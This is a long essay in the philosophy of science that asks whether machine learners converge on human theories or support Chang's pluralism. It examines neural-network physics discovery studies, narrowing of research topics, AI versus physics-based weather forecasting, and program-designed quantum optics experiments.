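The second experiment suggests that how long a plurality has lasted is an unreliable sign of whether it will endure. The gas observers could keep favouring phlogiston even while in touch with people who had good evidence against it. Someone who saw only two stable communities might mistake them for a healthy plural field. It is more useful to ask what keeps the accounts apart, and what would happen if that obstacle disappeared.

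| Rival accounts | What keeps them apart | What could bring them together |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas for water before the 1860s | Nobody could count the atoms in a molecule | Ways of counting them, which chemists found |
| Models of the Milky Way | Astronomers can only measure it from inside | Better measurements |
| Models of the nucleus | Calculating from the forces between nucleons is very hard | Better theory and more computing power |
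| Approaches to aggression | They measure different things and suit different interventions | More data would help only in part |

In the first three rows, scientists lack evidence or computing power. We should expect convergence in such cases, even if it takes a century. If the evidence kept improving and the accounts did not move closer, that would count against this expectation. In the last row, the approaches partly answer different questions. People will probably keep wanting both drugs and social programmes, so they will have reason to keep more than one approach.

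We can also look at what scientists do after someone joins two accounts or explains one by the other. Chemists stopped writing HO for water once they had H2O, because the new formula did everything the old one did, and did it better. Physicists still use the liquid-drop formula, although they know where it fails and largely why. A monist will call it a convenient approximation, and for predicting energies that seems right. The pluralist has a better case if physicists would still want the picture of a splitting drop when a computer could calculate everything from the forces, because they would then be keeping it for the understanding it gives.

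This pattern is awkward for pluralists. The plurality looks temporary where the accounts really contradict each other, as in the first three rows. The accounts conflict much less where it looks permanent, so a monist can tolerate them as answers to different questions. Chang's pluralism is most distinctive where a conflict is both real and lasting, and such cases are rare. The conflict between Bohm's version of quantum mechanics and the usual one may be an example, since no experiment can decide between them.

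## Do machine learners reach theories different from ours?

Lasting conflicts between theories may be rare partly because scientists have the same senses, learn from similar textbooks and read each other's papers. Machine science (inquiry carried out by AI systems, including the concepts they learn for themselves) could have a different starting point. If AI systems reached theories that work as well as ours but use different concepts, pluralists would have a striking new example. If they kept rediscovering our theories, convergentists would have better evidence than human history provides, because shared schooling could not explain the agreement.

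This argument only works for systems that haven't had the schooling. Neural networks that learn from physical measurements alone are therefore a better test than language models, which learn mostly from human writing. (A neural network is a large formula with many adjustable numbers. During training, a computer changes these numbers a little at a time until the formula's output fits the data.)

### Variables found from video

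Physicists describe a swinging pendulum with two variables, its angle and how fast the angle is changing. In *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021) tried to get a neural network to find such variables by itself from videos of nine systems, including pendulums, a lava lamp and a flame. One small colour frame contains 49,152 numbers, nearly all of them redundant.

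The first network squeezed each pair of frames into a shorter list of numbers and predicted the next pair from that list. The researchers then estimated how many independent numbers the list contained from how densely the data points were packed. Doubling the distance from a point doubles the number of neighbours within that distance if the points lie along a line, and quadruples it if they lie on a surface. A second network then compressed the list to as many numbers as the researchers had estimated.

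The method found the right number of variables for each system where physicists know it: two for a pendulum, four for a double pendulum and six for a double pendulum with an elastic arm. The researchers did rely a little on textbook physics, since they rounded each estimate to the nearest even number because positions and velocities come in pairs. But the variables were not the textbook ones. To convert between the two, Chen and colleagues trained another small network, using the correct answers for 30% of the data. This network estimated a single pendulum's angle from the new variables with an error of about 6 degrees, and a double pendulum's angles with an error of about 10 degrees.

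The number of variables points to convergence, but the variables themselves point to a mild plurality. It is mild because any two sets of variables that completely describe the pendulum determine each other, so one can be translated into the other. The translation may be very complicated, though, and a law that is simple in one set of variables can be too complicated to use in the other. A successor, *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024), therefore requires the learned variables to change smoothly over time, so that people can analyse them. This makes the method more useful, but it also pushes the network towards the kind of variables people prefer.

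### Two kinds of mechanics

Scientists who agree on the variables can still describe in more than one way how those variables change. For example, a weight on a spring has displacement *x* and velocity *v*. In units where the mass and the spring's stiffness are both 1, its kinetic energy is ½*v*², its potential energy is ½*x*², and its acceleration is −*x*.

William Rowan Hamilton's formulation of mechanics starts from the sum of the two energies:

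*H* = ½*v*² + ½*x*²

acceleration = −*H*ₓ = −*x*.

The subscript stands for a rate of change, so *H*ₓ is how fast *H* changes as *x* does. Joseph-Louis Lagrange's older formulation starts from the difference between the energies:

*L* = ½*v*² − ½*x*²

acceleration = (*L*ₓ − *L*ₓᵥ*v*)/*L*ᵥᵥ = −*x*.

Physicists can usually convert a Lagrangian description into a Hamiltonian one. They define the momentum *p* as *L*ᵥ, the derivative of the Lagrangian *L* with respect to velocity *v*, and calculate the Hamiltonian *H* = *pv* − *L*. For a spring with unit mass and stiffness, this gives ½*v*² + ½*x*². The conversion works whenever each momentum corresponds to a single velocity. A monist can therefore count the two descriptions as one theory, like Schrödinger's and Heisenberg's versions of quantum mechanics.

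In *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025) built a network that could learn either formulation or something else. For each physical system, the network learns a quantity *S* that depends on *x* and *v*, as *H* and *L* do. A final layer, shared by all the systems, predicts the acceleration as a sum of 172 candidate terms with adjustable weights. Four of the terms are *x*, *v*, *S*ₓ and *S*ᵥ. Another 24 multiply one of these four by a second derivative of *S* or by the inverse of a second derivative, and the other 144 multiply one of the four by two such factors. Hamilton's rule needs one of the 172 terms, and Lagrange's needs two.

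Each "AI scientist" in the experiment is one such network with its own random starting weights. Fu and colleagues trained up to 1,000 of them, first on the spring and then on more and more systems at once: a pendulum, gravity, a spring moving at close to the speed of light, and two invented systems. Some networks that had succeeded on the spring failed on a later system, and a few of these recovered when trained on more systems. One network trained on the spring alone spread its prediction over 42 terms, although one would have been enough. The surviving theories became simpler as the number of systems grew, but they still had more than six important terms on average after all six systems.

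The researchers classified the theories by whether *S* combined the kinetic and potential energies with the same sign, as *H* does, or with opposite signs, as *L* does. On the spring and the pendulum, over 90% of the networks had learned something like *H*. On the harder systems, they shifted towards *L*. The researchers also tested how well they could transform the networks' terms into those of each formulation, on a scale where 1 is a perfect fit. For the fast spring, the scores were 0.9999 for Lagrange and 0.9995 for Hamilton. For a double pendulum, which they studied separately, the scores were 0.97 for Lagrange and 0.73 for Hamilton.

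The shift is less impressive than it sounds. Hamilton's formulation needs momenta, and the networks received only velocities. For the slow spring the two are equal in these units, but near the speed of light momentum grows faster than velocity, so Hamilton's simple rule fails. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of coordinates rules out a good Hamiltonian fit on the harder systems and that the shift is therefore not very surprising. (This doesn't obviously explain why it started with gravity, where the networks' velocities were still as good as momenta.)

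The main conclusion of "Do Two AI Scientists Agree?" is that they do. The evidence comes from 50 networks trained on the same system, whose internal activity was strongly correlated once reduced to its main pattern. But an appendix adds that, for the simple systems, this pattern mostly corresponds to the true acceleration. Any two networks that predict the acceleration correctly would then agree by this measure, whatever their theories. The networks also differed only in their random starting weights, and all had to express their theory through a single quantity *S*. The experiment therefore points to convergence only among learners that were very similar to begin with.

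A network can also predict well with a formula that differs from the textbook's. *Learning Schwarzschild Geodesic Motion with Lagrangian Neural Networks* (2026) describes a network that learned a Lagrangian for motion around a black hole. The textbook Lagrangian is the same in every direction around the hole, and physicists derive the conservation of angular momentum from this symmetry. The learned one varied slightly with direction, so a physicist could not derive the conservation law directly from it, although the variation didn't show in the predicted paths. This lends slight support to plurality, unless the variation is just a training error.

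### From orbits to Newton's law

Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses before Newton explained them with a law of force. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits also moves from predicting them to a law of force. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly.

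They then trained it further, on a small amount of data, to output the force on each planet, and had a computer search for a formula that fitted its answers. The right formula is *F* ∝ *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses and *r* is the distance between them. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One of them was

*F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)),

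in which gravity doesn't depend on distance at all. For comparison, the researchers trained a model to which they had given the true positions, velocities and masses, and the search recovered Newton's law from it every time. They conclude that the transformer relied on a collection of rules of thumb. This would be poor support for pluralism, since a system of practice needs some coherence, and a new law of gravity for every sample has none.

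Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that the extra training destroyed the information it was supposed to reveal. They repeated the experiment without changing the network's weights, and used a probe, a simple linear formula, to estimate the force from the network's internal activity. On solar systems unlike those in the training data, the probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.05 for the network's own estimates after the extra training. All the stars in the extra data had the same mass, and the network had lost some of its information about speed and distance while adapting to this narrow set.

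Much of the probe's success came from the network rather than from the probe's own training on the correct answers, since the same probe reached only 0.45 when applied directly to the raw data. The researchers also tried their method on a simulated supernova, which their networks predicted badly, and the probe found almost nothing there. But a probe can't establish whether a network uses the information it contains. Vafa and colleagues had already raised this objection, and they tested what the network does with a new task instead, so both results can be correct.

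In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found that they could choose which theory a transformer learned. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so their network had to learn which bins were close together. Liu and colleagues supplied exact coordinates and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up. They then varied how many past positions the network received before each prediction. The table shows how well probes could recover Newton's forces and the shapes of Kepler's ellipses, again on a scale where 1 is perfect.

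| Past positions supplied | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

A network given 100 positions can fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve, but one given only two has to compute how the planet's motion is changing at that moment, which depends on the force acting on it. The Keplerian networks predicted better over long stretches because a long record averages out the noise. Liu and colleagues speculate that the Newtonian ones will do better in unfamiliar situations.

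This is the best example of plurality among the physics experiments. Two networks of the same type learned about the same planets but arrived at different theories, and the less fundamental theory predicted better. A convergentist can fairly answer that Newton's law implies Kepler's ellipses, so the theories never conflicted. The researchers also got the Newtonian result by supplying exactly two positions, which they knew were enough because they knew Newton's law.

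A more basic limitation of all the probes, which Liu and colleagues mention, is that researchers must know what to look for. A probe for force can detect force or fail to, but it can't detect a concept nobody has thought of, and its failure isn't evidence of an alien physics. These experiments could therefore confirm that a network had rediscovered Newton or Kepler, but they could hardly have shown that it had discovered something else.

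### When prediction can't decide

Yuan and Liu (2026) show in *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* that even perfect predictions may not determine a law. Suppose one force weakens with the square of the distance, like gravity, and another grows in proportion to the distance, like the pull of a spring. Choose units in which both cause an acceleration of 1 at distance 1. An object that starts there and moves sideways at speed 1 travels in the same circle at the same speed under either force, so nobody could tell from a recording of its motion, however long and precise, which force is acting.

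A different experiment, releasing the object from rest at distance 2, can tell the two laws apart. The first law gives an acceleration of ¼ and the second gives 2, so after 0.4 units of time the predicted positions are about 0.14 apart. Yuan and Liu prove a general version of this result. Under certain mathematical conditions, a learner can recover the true law to any accuracy if and only if, for every two different laws, some available experiment would tell them apart.

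This supports convergence among learners that can do the right experiments, whether they are people or machines. But the theorem assumes that all learners use the same coordinates, so it doesn't cover those that find their own variables, as Chen's networks did. It also treats two formulas as the same law if they describe the same motion, so it wouldn't rule out either Hamilton's or Lagrange's version.

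AI systems still struggle to do the right experiments. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) reports a test in which 12 language models explored simulated worlds with altered laws of physics. GPT-6 Astra discovered the alterations in 16.7% of its runs, and the other 11 models never did. Claude Opus 5 also named the right laws in 16.7% of its runs, but never with adequate experimental support. In a typical failure, a model noticed that some red balls attract each other but didn't find out how the attraction depends on distance. The test measures skill, and it isn't evidence for convergence or plurality because the researchers fixed the right answers beforehand.

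### Ideas from language models

When a language model agrees with human scientists, the agreement is weak evidence of convergence, because the model learned from their papers. In one experiment, different models also produced hypotheses similar to each other's. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes the experiment, which used 12 models from four companies and measured the effective number of distinct hypotheses, counting near-duplicates as less than one each. On one set of papers, ten hypotheses from a single model amounted to 2.9 distinct ones, and ten hypotheses from ten different models amounted to only 3.6.

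*AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (Tang and Yang 2026) reports something similar on a larger scale. Tang and Yang generated 219,655 research ideas by combining five language models with five systems that let such models do research. The ideas were more concentrated than human papers in the same area and stayed much closer to the papers they started from than later human work did. They also resembled future human research less. So the systems were not simply reaching the next human ideas sooner, but they had not found a distinctive line of their own either.

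These results show machines converging on what is already common in the literature. Convergentists need evidence that inquirers who start from different places arrive at the same theory, but the language models all start from roughly the same place and stay close to it.

Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *The Alien Space of Science*, tried to make machine learners go further. They had a language model break 16,068 papers about language models into short statements of method, then grouped similar statements into 273 recurring "idea atoms". An average paper contains three or four. They then looked for combinations of atoms that make sense but that nobody in the field is likely to think of.

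The researchers trained two small networks for this. One learned which atoms tend to occur together in real papers, and so scores a combination for coherence. The other learned which atoms tend to belong to the same author's work. It compares a combination with the past work of 39,791 authors, and the combination counts as unavailable if even the closest group of authors is far from it. With *C* for coherence and *U* for unavailability, both measured relative to the other candidates, a combination's score is

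(1 − *β*)*C* + *β**U*.

For example, with *β* at 0.7, a combination scores 0.7 if it is one unit above average for unavailability and average for coherence, but 0.3 if it is one unit above average for coherence and average for unavailability. Artiles and colleagues used this setting to rank all 3,353,896 possible combinations of three atoms and kept the top 300. A language model then turned each of those into a short research proposal.

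For comparison, they had Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro choose 300 combinations from the same list of atoms, either in separate requests or all at once, and also drew 300 at random. Ten people with postgraduate degrees then rated a sample of the proposals without knowing how each combination was chosen.

| Method of choosing | Effective number of distinct ideas | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
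| Alien sampling | 225 | 4.03 |
| Claude, separate requests | 57 | 4.03 |
| Claude, all at once | 198 | not rated |
| Gemini, separate requests | 97 | 3.68 |
| Gemini, all at once | 183 | not rated |
| Random | 250 | 3.75 |

The alien ideas were much more varied than those Claude produced in separate requests, and were rated just as good on average. But asking Claude for all 300 ideas at once closed most of the gap in variety. The ratings cover only ten ideas per method, and the random combinations scored slightly higher than Gemini's ideas. Perhaps the language model that wrote the proposals could make almost any combination sound reasonable.

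The difference was clearer in a further test, in which an automated system developed ten ideas from each method, ran small experiments and wrote reports. Two of Claude's ten ideas were about interpretability, the study of what happens inside networks, but eight of the ten resulting reports were. None of the alien ideas shifted toward interpretability. Language models seem to return to familiar subjects while doing research as well as when choosing a topic.

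Artiles and colleagues also rebuilt the system using only papers from before 2025, to see whether it would pick out combinations that appeared in papers that year. When they ranked combinations by coherence alone, the top 10,000 out of 1.14 million included 762 of the 2,424 combinations that people later published, about 36 times as many as expected by chance. Only 29 of the 762 had not appeared in any earlier paper. With *β* at 0.4 there were fewer matches, 453, but 40 of them were new. At 0.9 there were none.

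This shows the scores capture something real, but it is an odd test of alien ideas, since an idea passes only if human researchers think of it within a year. A complete failure at 0.9 could mean the ideas were bad or truly alien. As the researchers say, the method also can't create new atoms. Every concept in an alien idea comes from a paper that people in the field can read, so none of these ideas is incommensurable with human science. The work points to plurality in what scientists study, not in the concepts they use.

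### Is research getting narrower?

If language models favour familiar ideas, scientists who rely on them might do so too. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), a study for OpenAI, analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Scientists exploring research directions often asked it to propose what to investigate, while those developing a specific question usually supplied the idea themselves.

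The largest study of narrowing, *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), covers 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. It finds that scientists who use AI in their research publish 3.02 times as many papers as those who don't and receive 4.84 times as many citations, but their work as a whole moves towards the areas with the most data. The range of topics shrinks by 4.63% and interaction between scientists falls by 22%, according to the study's figures as reported in a Chinese news article, 虎嗅网's *AI for Science最难学会的，是换一个问题* (2026). *When AI Meets Science* (2026) finds a similar pattern in work from 2004 to 2024. In most fields, the share of papers on the five most popular topics is 20 percentage points higher among AI-based papers than among the rest.

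Most of the years these studies cover came before ChatGPT, so the results are largely about older kinds of machine learning. The results also don't prove that AI caused the concentration. Machine learning needs a lot of data, and having a lot of data may lead a scientist to choose both the popular topic and the AI method.

Two other studies look at the period since language models became common. *More of the same?* (2026) finds that a growing share of papers contains passages similar in meaning to those in recent work, with the largest increase as scientists took up language models. It treats the models as a plausible cause of the latest rise in a trend that was already under way. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) compares the vocabulary of papers before and after 2022. The variety of topics barely changed in physics and mathematics but fell in the health and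 life sciences, much more steeply after 2022. Computer science papers also became more alike, which the study attributes to researchers concentrating on deep learning and generative AI, not to their using AI to write papers.

*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) associates the use of AI with more novel papers. This is compatible with the other studies' findings, because each paper can be more novel while the collection becomes less varied. Suppose a hundred biologists who used to work on a hundred different problems all apply the same new AI method to proteins. Each paper may combine things that nobody has combined before, yet the hundred papers will be more alike than before. The study also finds that the effect depends on how scientists use AI. Adapting it to a field's own problems is associated with more new subject matter and more citations.

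The evidence for narrowing is therefore fairly strong for work that uses machine learning as a method, and mixed for the effect of language models on science as a whole. But a narrower range of topics isn't convergence in the philosophers' sense. Biologists could all study protein folding and still have five rival theories of it, or study a hundred topics and accept one theory for each. These studies measure topics, wording and citations, so they can't show whether AI is reducing the number of rival theories within a field, which is what Chang would most want to know.

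## Learned and physics-based methods on the same problems

In weather forecasting, a learned method now competes directly with one built from theory. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), which calculates the weather from the laws of physics. Since February 2025 the centre has also run the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), a neural network trained on past weather. The meteorologists who compare the two are not testing Chang's philosophy, so all judgments below about systems of practice, coherence or the benefits of plurality are this report's interpretations of their results.

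### How each method makes a forecast

A physics-based forecast starts from an estimate of the present state of the whole atmosphere, which meteorologists call an analysis. Observations alone can't provide one, because much of the world has few instruments. Forecasters therefore combine the observations with a short forecast that the physics model made a few hours earlier. As a made-up example, suppose the short forecast for one place is 20 °C, with a typical error of 1 °C, and a thermometer there reads 23 °C, with a typical error of 2 °C. Weighting each number by one over its squared error gives

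(20/1² + 23/2²) / (1/1² + 1/2²) = 20.6 °C.

ECMWF's method, 4D-Var, does something similar for the whole atmosphere at once. It looks for the starting state from which the physics model would best reproduce several hours of observations.

The model then divides the atmosphere into cells. In HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution forecast, the cells are about 9 km wide and stacked in 137 levels, according to *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026). A supercomputer uses equations for motion, heat and moisture to calculate how each cell will change over the next few minutes, updates all the cells, and repeats the calculation. The model uses approximate formulas for clouds and other things smaller than a cell. To estimate the uncertainty, ECMWF also runs the model 50 times from slightly different starting states. If 15 of the 50 runs in this "ensemble"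 have rain in Paris, the forecast chance of rain is 30%.

A learned model replaces the equations with a network. According to its documentation, ECMWF trains its AIFS ensemble first on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, from 1979 to 2022, and then on more recent analyses. The network learns to predict the atmosphere six hours ahead. To make a forecast, it starts from the latest analysis, predicts the next six hours, and uses that prediction as the next starting point. A 15-day forecast takes 60 such steps, each needing only one run of the network per ensemble member (*AIFS-CRPS*, 2024).

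During training, the computer adjusts the ensemble version of the network to minimise a score of roughly this form:

average distance from the members to the actual outcome − ½ × average distance between members.

The second part rewards spread, so the network can't do well by making every member the same safe guess.

Learned forecasts are very cheap. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes*, note that a network can produce one in minutes on a single graphics processor, while a physics-based system needs a supercomputer. (This leaves out the cost of training the network, and of producing the analysis it starts from.)

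### Ordinary weather

Learned models now beat physics-based ones on most average scores. ECMWF found that the AIFS single forecast and ensemble both beat their IFS counterparts on most quantities, near the ground and higher up. AIFS v2, introduced in May 2026, also predicts ocean waves. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that its wave-height errors are about 10% lower than those of the IFS.

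In *WeatherNext 3* (2026), Rasp, Babenko and colleagues compared Google's WeatherNext 3 with the AIFS ensemble over six weeks in July and August 2026. WeatherNext 3's errors for the upper atmosphere were about 10% lower in the first week of the forecast. It also beat its predecessor by about 5%, adding roughly six hours of useful forecast in a little over a year, whereas physics-based forecasting has traditionally gained about a day per decade.

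WeatherNext 3's errors in forecasting temperatures at weather stations were up to 40% lower than those of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. The comparison somewhat favors WeatherNext 3, because it had trained on data from other weather stations, while the researchers corrected the physics-based forecasts only for altitude. Individual WeatherNext 3 forecasts also contain faint hexagonal patterns from the network's internal grid, and predicted station temperatures can jump between six-hour blocks.

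### Record-breaking weather

A model's average score is weak evidence of how well it predicts rare events. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested whether networks can predict weather more extreme than anything in their training data. For each place and calendar month, they used the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind in ERA5 between 1979 and 2017 as the records. They looked for later cases that broke these records and found 162,751 heat records on land in 2020 alone, counting each place and time separately.

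The physics-based HRES had smaller errors on record-breaking weather than every learned model at almost all forecast lengths. The networks' forecasts were too cool for heat records and too warm for cold records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken. The forecasts behaved as if softly capped near the most extreme value in the training data. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the networks essentially interpolating between past cases, whereas physical laws also apply outside them.

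Part of the gap may come from the kind of forecast these networks make. Suppose that tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 30 °C or 40 °C, and the record is 38 °C. A network trained to minimise its squared error will predict 35 °C, so it will not forecast a new record, although it has correctly learned that the chance of one is one half. HRES simulates one possible course of the weather, so it will sometimes forecast 40 °C.

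Grading forecasts only on days when a record fell also favours models that predict too many records, since false alarms cost them nothing. Zhang and colleagues knew this and ran other tests, which HRES also won. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, looked at the problem again for 2022, with Zhang now as a co-author. From the rates they report, one can work out what happened for every 100 heat records:

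| Model | Records forecast | Records missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics-based) | 53 | 47 | 99 |
| GraphCast (learned) | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| Aurora (learned) | 27 | 73 | 11 |
| Pangu-Weather (learned) | 18 | 82 | 18 |

The best model depends on how much harm each kind of error does. On these figures, HRES is better than Aurora if failing to predict a record does more than about three times as much harm as a false alarm. Otherwise, Aurora is better. A hospital preparing for heat might prefer HRES, and a city deciding whether to cancel a festival might prefer Aurora.

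A single system could serve both users if it gave reliable probabilities, even though this looks like a case of Chang's argument that different aims call for different systems. The hospital could act when the chance of a record reaches 10%, and the city when it reaches 60%. Biegert and colleagues also found that the forecasts contain roughly the same amount of information about extremes. The models differ mainly in how readily they predict a record, which forecasters can adjust afterwards.

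Wessel and colleagues compared two learned ensembles, which do give probabilities, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on heat over land in 2022. Between 39% and 45% of record high temperatures were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2, the better of the two learned ensembles. In London on 19 July, the temperature was higher than in every member of the physics-based ensemble, even in the forecast made 12 hours earlier. The learned ensembles also gave more accurate probabilities of record heat.

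The result depends partly on which data are treated as the truth. One standard dataset has 622,799 heat records for 2022 and another has 795,818, but only 317,268 appear in both. When ERA5 was treated as the truth, the physics-based ensemble forecast some records better, mostly at night. When the forecasts were checked against thermometers at 5,778 weather stations, the learned ensembles again did better, though less clearly. They missed 50–52% of records entirely, while the physics-based ensemble missed 62–63%. This study covers only one variable in one year, but it removes most of the reason to think that physics-based models are better at forecasting extreme heat.

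Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that FGN, the method behind WeatherNext 2, predicted a tropical cyclone's position better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms they could compare in 2025. But FGN underestimated the strongest winds, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference on average.

### Which of Chang's benefits appear

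Forecasters can divide the domain, as Chang recommends, by taking a cyclone's path from a learned model and its peak winds from a physics-based one. This division may not last, because WeatherNext 3 has a separate output for cyclone winds, trained on records of observed storms. The supposed division between ordinary weather and extreme heat already looks doubtful after a few months of research.

Hybrids are older than AI forecasting. Meteorologists have corrected physics-based forecasts with statistics for decades. In the version that Wessel and colleagues tested, leaving out a seasonal adjustment,

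corrected average = *a* + *b* × ensemble average

corrected variance = *c* + *d* × ensemble variance,

where a computer fits *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* to past forecasts at each place. This simple correction cut the share of heat records above every physics-based member from 39–45% to 9–16%, about as low as for the learned ensembles. But the corrected forecasts predicted too many records, and on the scores that count false alarms as well the learned models stayed ahead. Newer hybrids go further. Some researchers replace parts of a physics model with networks, and ECMWF says that feeding observations into AIFS is "already showing promise".

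Competition has clearly improved how researchers compare the two kinds of model. The claim that physics-based models are better at extremes led other researchers to examine what the usual scores measure. It is harder to tell whether competition has improved the physics-based models, which were getting better long before learned models began competing with them.

Using both learned and physics-based models also provides Chang's hedge against surprise, but using several learned models adds less to it. Zhang and colleagues found that the five networks tended to go wrong on the same events, perhaps because they had trained on the same data, so together they offer less protection than five independent models would. Zhang and colleagues recommend funding and running both kinds of model in parallel.

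### What the learned models depend on

The main objection to counting AIFS and the IFS as two systems is that AIFS can't run without the IFS. AIFS starts every forecast from an analysis that the IFS helped to make, and its main training data, ERA5, comes from an earlier version of the IFS. *Learning from nature* (2025) explains that the physics model fills the gaps between observations in such data, and that networks then learn the physical relationships it used. In the temperature example, a network would train on 20.6 °C, a number that comes more from the physics model than from the thermometer.

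Changes to the physics-based system show how strongly the learned one depends on it. When ECMWF upgraded the IFS in 2026, it changed the treatment of the ocean and sea ice, which changed the analyses. Clare and colleagues report that when the first version of AIFS started from the new analyses, its errors in near-surface temperature rose by up to 20%. ECMWF had to retrain it. *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* (Chantry, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how five months of trial data from the new IFS were mixed into the last stage of training. This solved most of the problem, though not in the Arctic.

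An earlier change to the IFS caused an outbreak of "rain pox", in which AIFS predicted blobs of rain far from any real weather system (ECMWF 2026). The network had learned an unphysical link between soil moisture and rain, and a new version of the IFS had changed the soil moisture values that AIFS started from. ECMWF retrained the network to rely less on soil moisture, and its scores improved slightly. The case resembles El Mawas's biologist, who finds a cell's nucleus despite being wrong about what the stain attaches to. Forecasting with AIFS looked coherent in Chang's sense, but part of its success depended on a relationship that held only under the old conditions.

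The dependence also weakens some otherwise interesting evidence for convergence. In real cyclones, stronger winds go with lower pressure at the centre. FGN's training scored each variable and place separately, so nothing directly rewarded it for reproducing this relationship. Chalumeau and colleagues still found that its storms matched the relationship in ECMWF's analyses, once they allowed for its weak winds. But FGN had trained on analyses of this kind, so it may have learned the relationship partly from the human physics used to produce them.

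In late 2026 the leading AI weather models still depended on physics-based ones. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026), an October review, finds that most AI weather models start from an analysis. WeatherNext 3 adds hourly satellite images, station readings and rainfall estimates, but it still takes two analyses as input, and most of its upper-atmosphere training data came from ERA5 and ECMWF's forecasts.

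Some researchers are trying to forecast the weather without any physics models. *An update on AI–DOP* (McNally, Lessig and colleagues, 2025) reported the first skilful forecasts several days ahead from a network using observations alone. *OCELOT* (2026) describes a similar research prototype at the US National Weather Service. *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (2026) presents ObsCast, a regional system that uses no data from physics models in training or forecasting and matches the best short-range regional forecasts. The paper also reports that networks working only from observations generally remain well behind operational physics-based systems. The gains could still be large. ECMWF workshop slides cite an estimate that better models could extend useful forecasts by one or two days, and better starting conditions by four or five.

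Chang allows more than one way of dividing up what people do, so his definition of a system of practice leaves open whether AIFS and the IFS are one system or two. A practical test is whether either could continue without the other. Lavoisier borrowed the recipe for Priestley's gas, but could keep making it whatever Priestley did. AIFS, however, starts from ECMWF's analyses and couldn't run without them, while the IFS would run as before without AIFS. They therefore seem better described as one system with two ways of carrying out its last step. ObsCast is more plausibly a separate system, but only for short forecasts in one region.

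The two methods aren't rival theories of the atmosphere either. A meteorologist can use AIFS and still believe all the IFS's equations, just as Smart's astronomer could calculate with Ptolemy's system while believing Copernicus.

### Experiments that a program designed

Physicists who use programs to design experiments also rely on one theory throughout, but here they have learned something from the machine's results. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, describe Mario Krenn's own research, in which programs search for arrangements of laboratory equipment that will produce a chosen result. The targets have included very sensitive detectors for gravitational waves and complicated forms of entanglement between photons. (Entangled photons give measurement results that are linked more closely than separate properties of each photon could explain.)

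The programs found designs that no physicist had been able to find, and researchers have built many of them. In 2017, one design revealed a new way of entangling photons. But the designs come without explanations, and Krenn and Champion say it usually takes weeks to understand the physics behind one.

Krenn's group wanted designs that people could learn from more quickly. They adopted a criterion from the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks, who hold that scientists understand something if they have a theory whose characteristic consequences they can recognise "without performing exact calculations". In 2021 the group introduced Theseus, a program built with this aim. It represents an experiment as a graph, a set of points joined by lines, and removes whatever the solution doesn't need.

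In a simple example of how a graph helps, four points *A*, *B*, *C* and *D* represent detectors, and each line represents a crystal that can send one photon to each of the two detectors it joins. Crystals *AB* and *CD* produce only horizontally polarised photons, and crystals *AC* and *BD* only vertically polarised ones. Physicists keep only the runs in which two pairs of photons appear and every detector receives one photon. In these runs, either *AB* and *CD* fired, or *AC* and *BD* did, because any other two crystals would leave a detector empty. The four photons are therefore all horizontal or all vertical. If nothing in the apparatus could reveal which crystals fired, the two possibilities combine into one quantum state and the photons are entangled. A physicist can see this from the graph by looking for ways to pair up all the points, without calculating the full quantum state.

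Krenn and Champion give one example of a principle they could reuse. They asked Theseus for a way to produce "heralded" entanglement between qubits, which have two basic states. In heralded entanglement, detecting some photons signals that others are entangled, without disturbing them. They immediately recognised the structure that made the solution work and extended it to particles with more than two states, which could be useful in future quantum networks. They still use generalisations from Theseus for most of their design work in quantum optics.

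This is the clearer of the two examples of what Chang hopes interaction will produce. Physicists took an idea from a machine's results and used it on a problem the machine had not solved. The case is weaker evidence for lasting plurality, because the program searched among experiments that quantum mechanics already allows, and the new principle became part of ordinary quantum optics once physicists understood it. The account also comes from the researchers themselves and describes a success, so we can't infer from it how many machine designs contain a principle people could reuse.

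## Could human and machine science stay distinct and useful to each other?

In weather forecasting and in Krenn's design of experiments, people did one science and used machines for part of the work. A more radical proposal is that machine science could become a separate scheme that only partly overlaps with human science. Each would have concepts the other lacks, both would work, and people could still use some of what the machines found.

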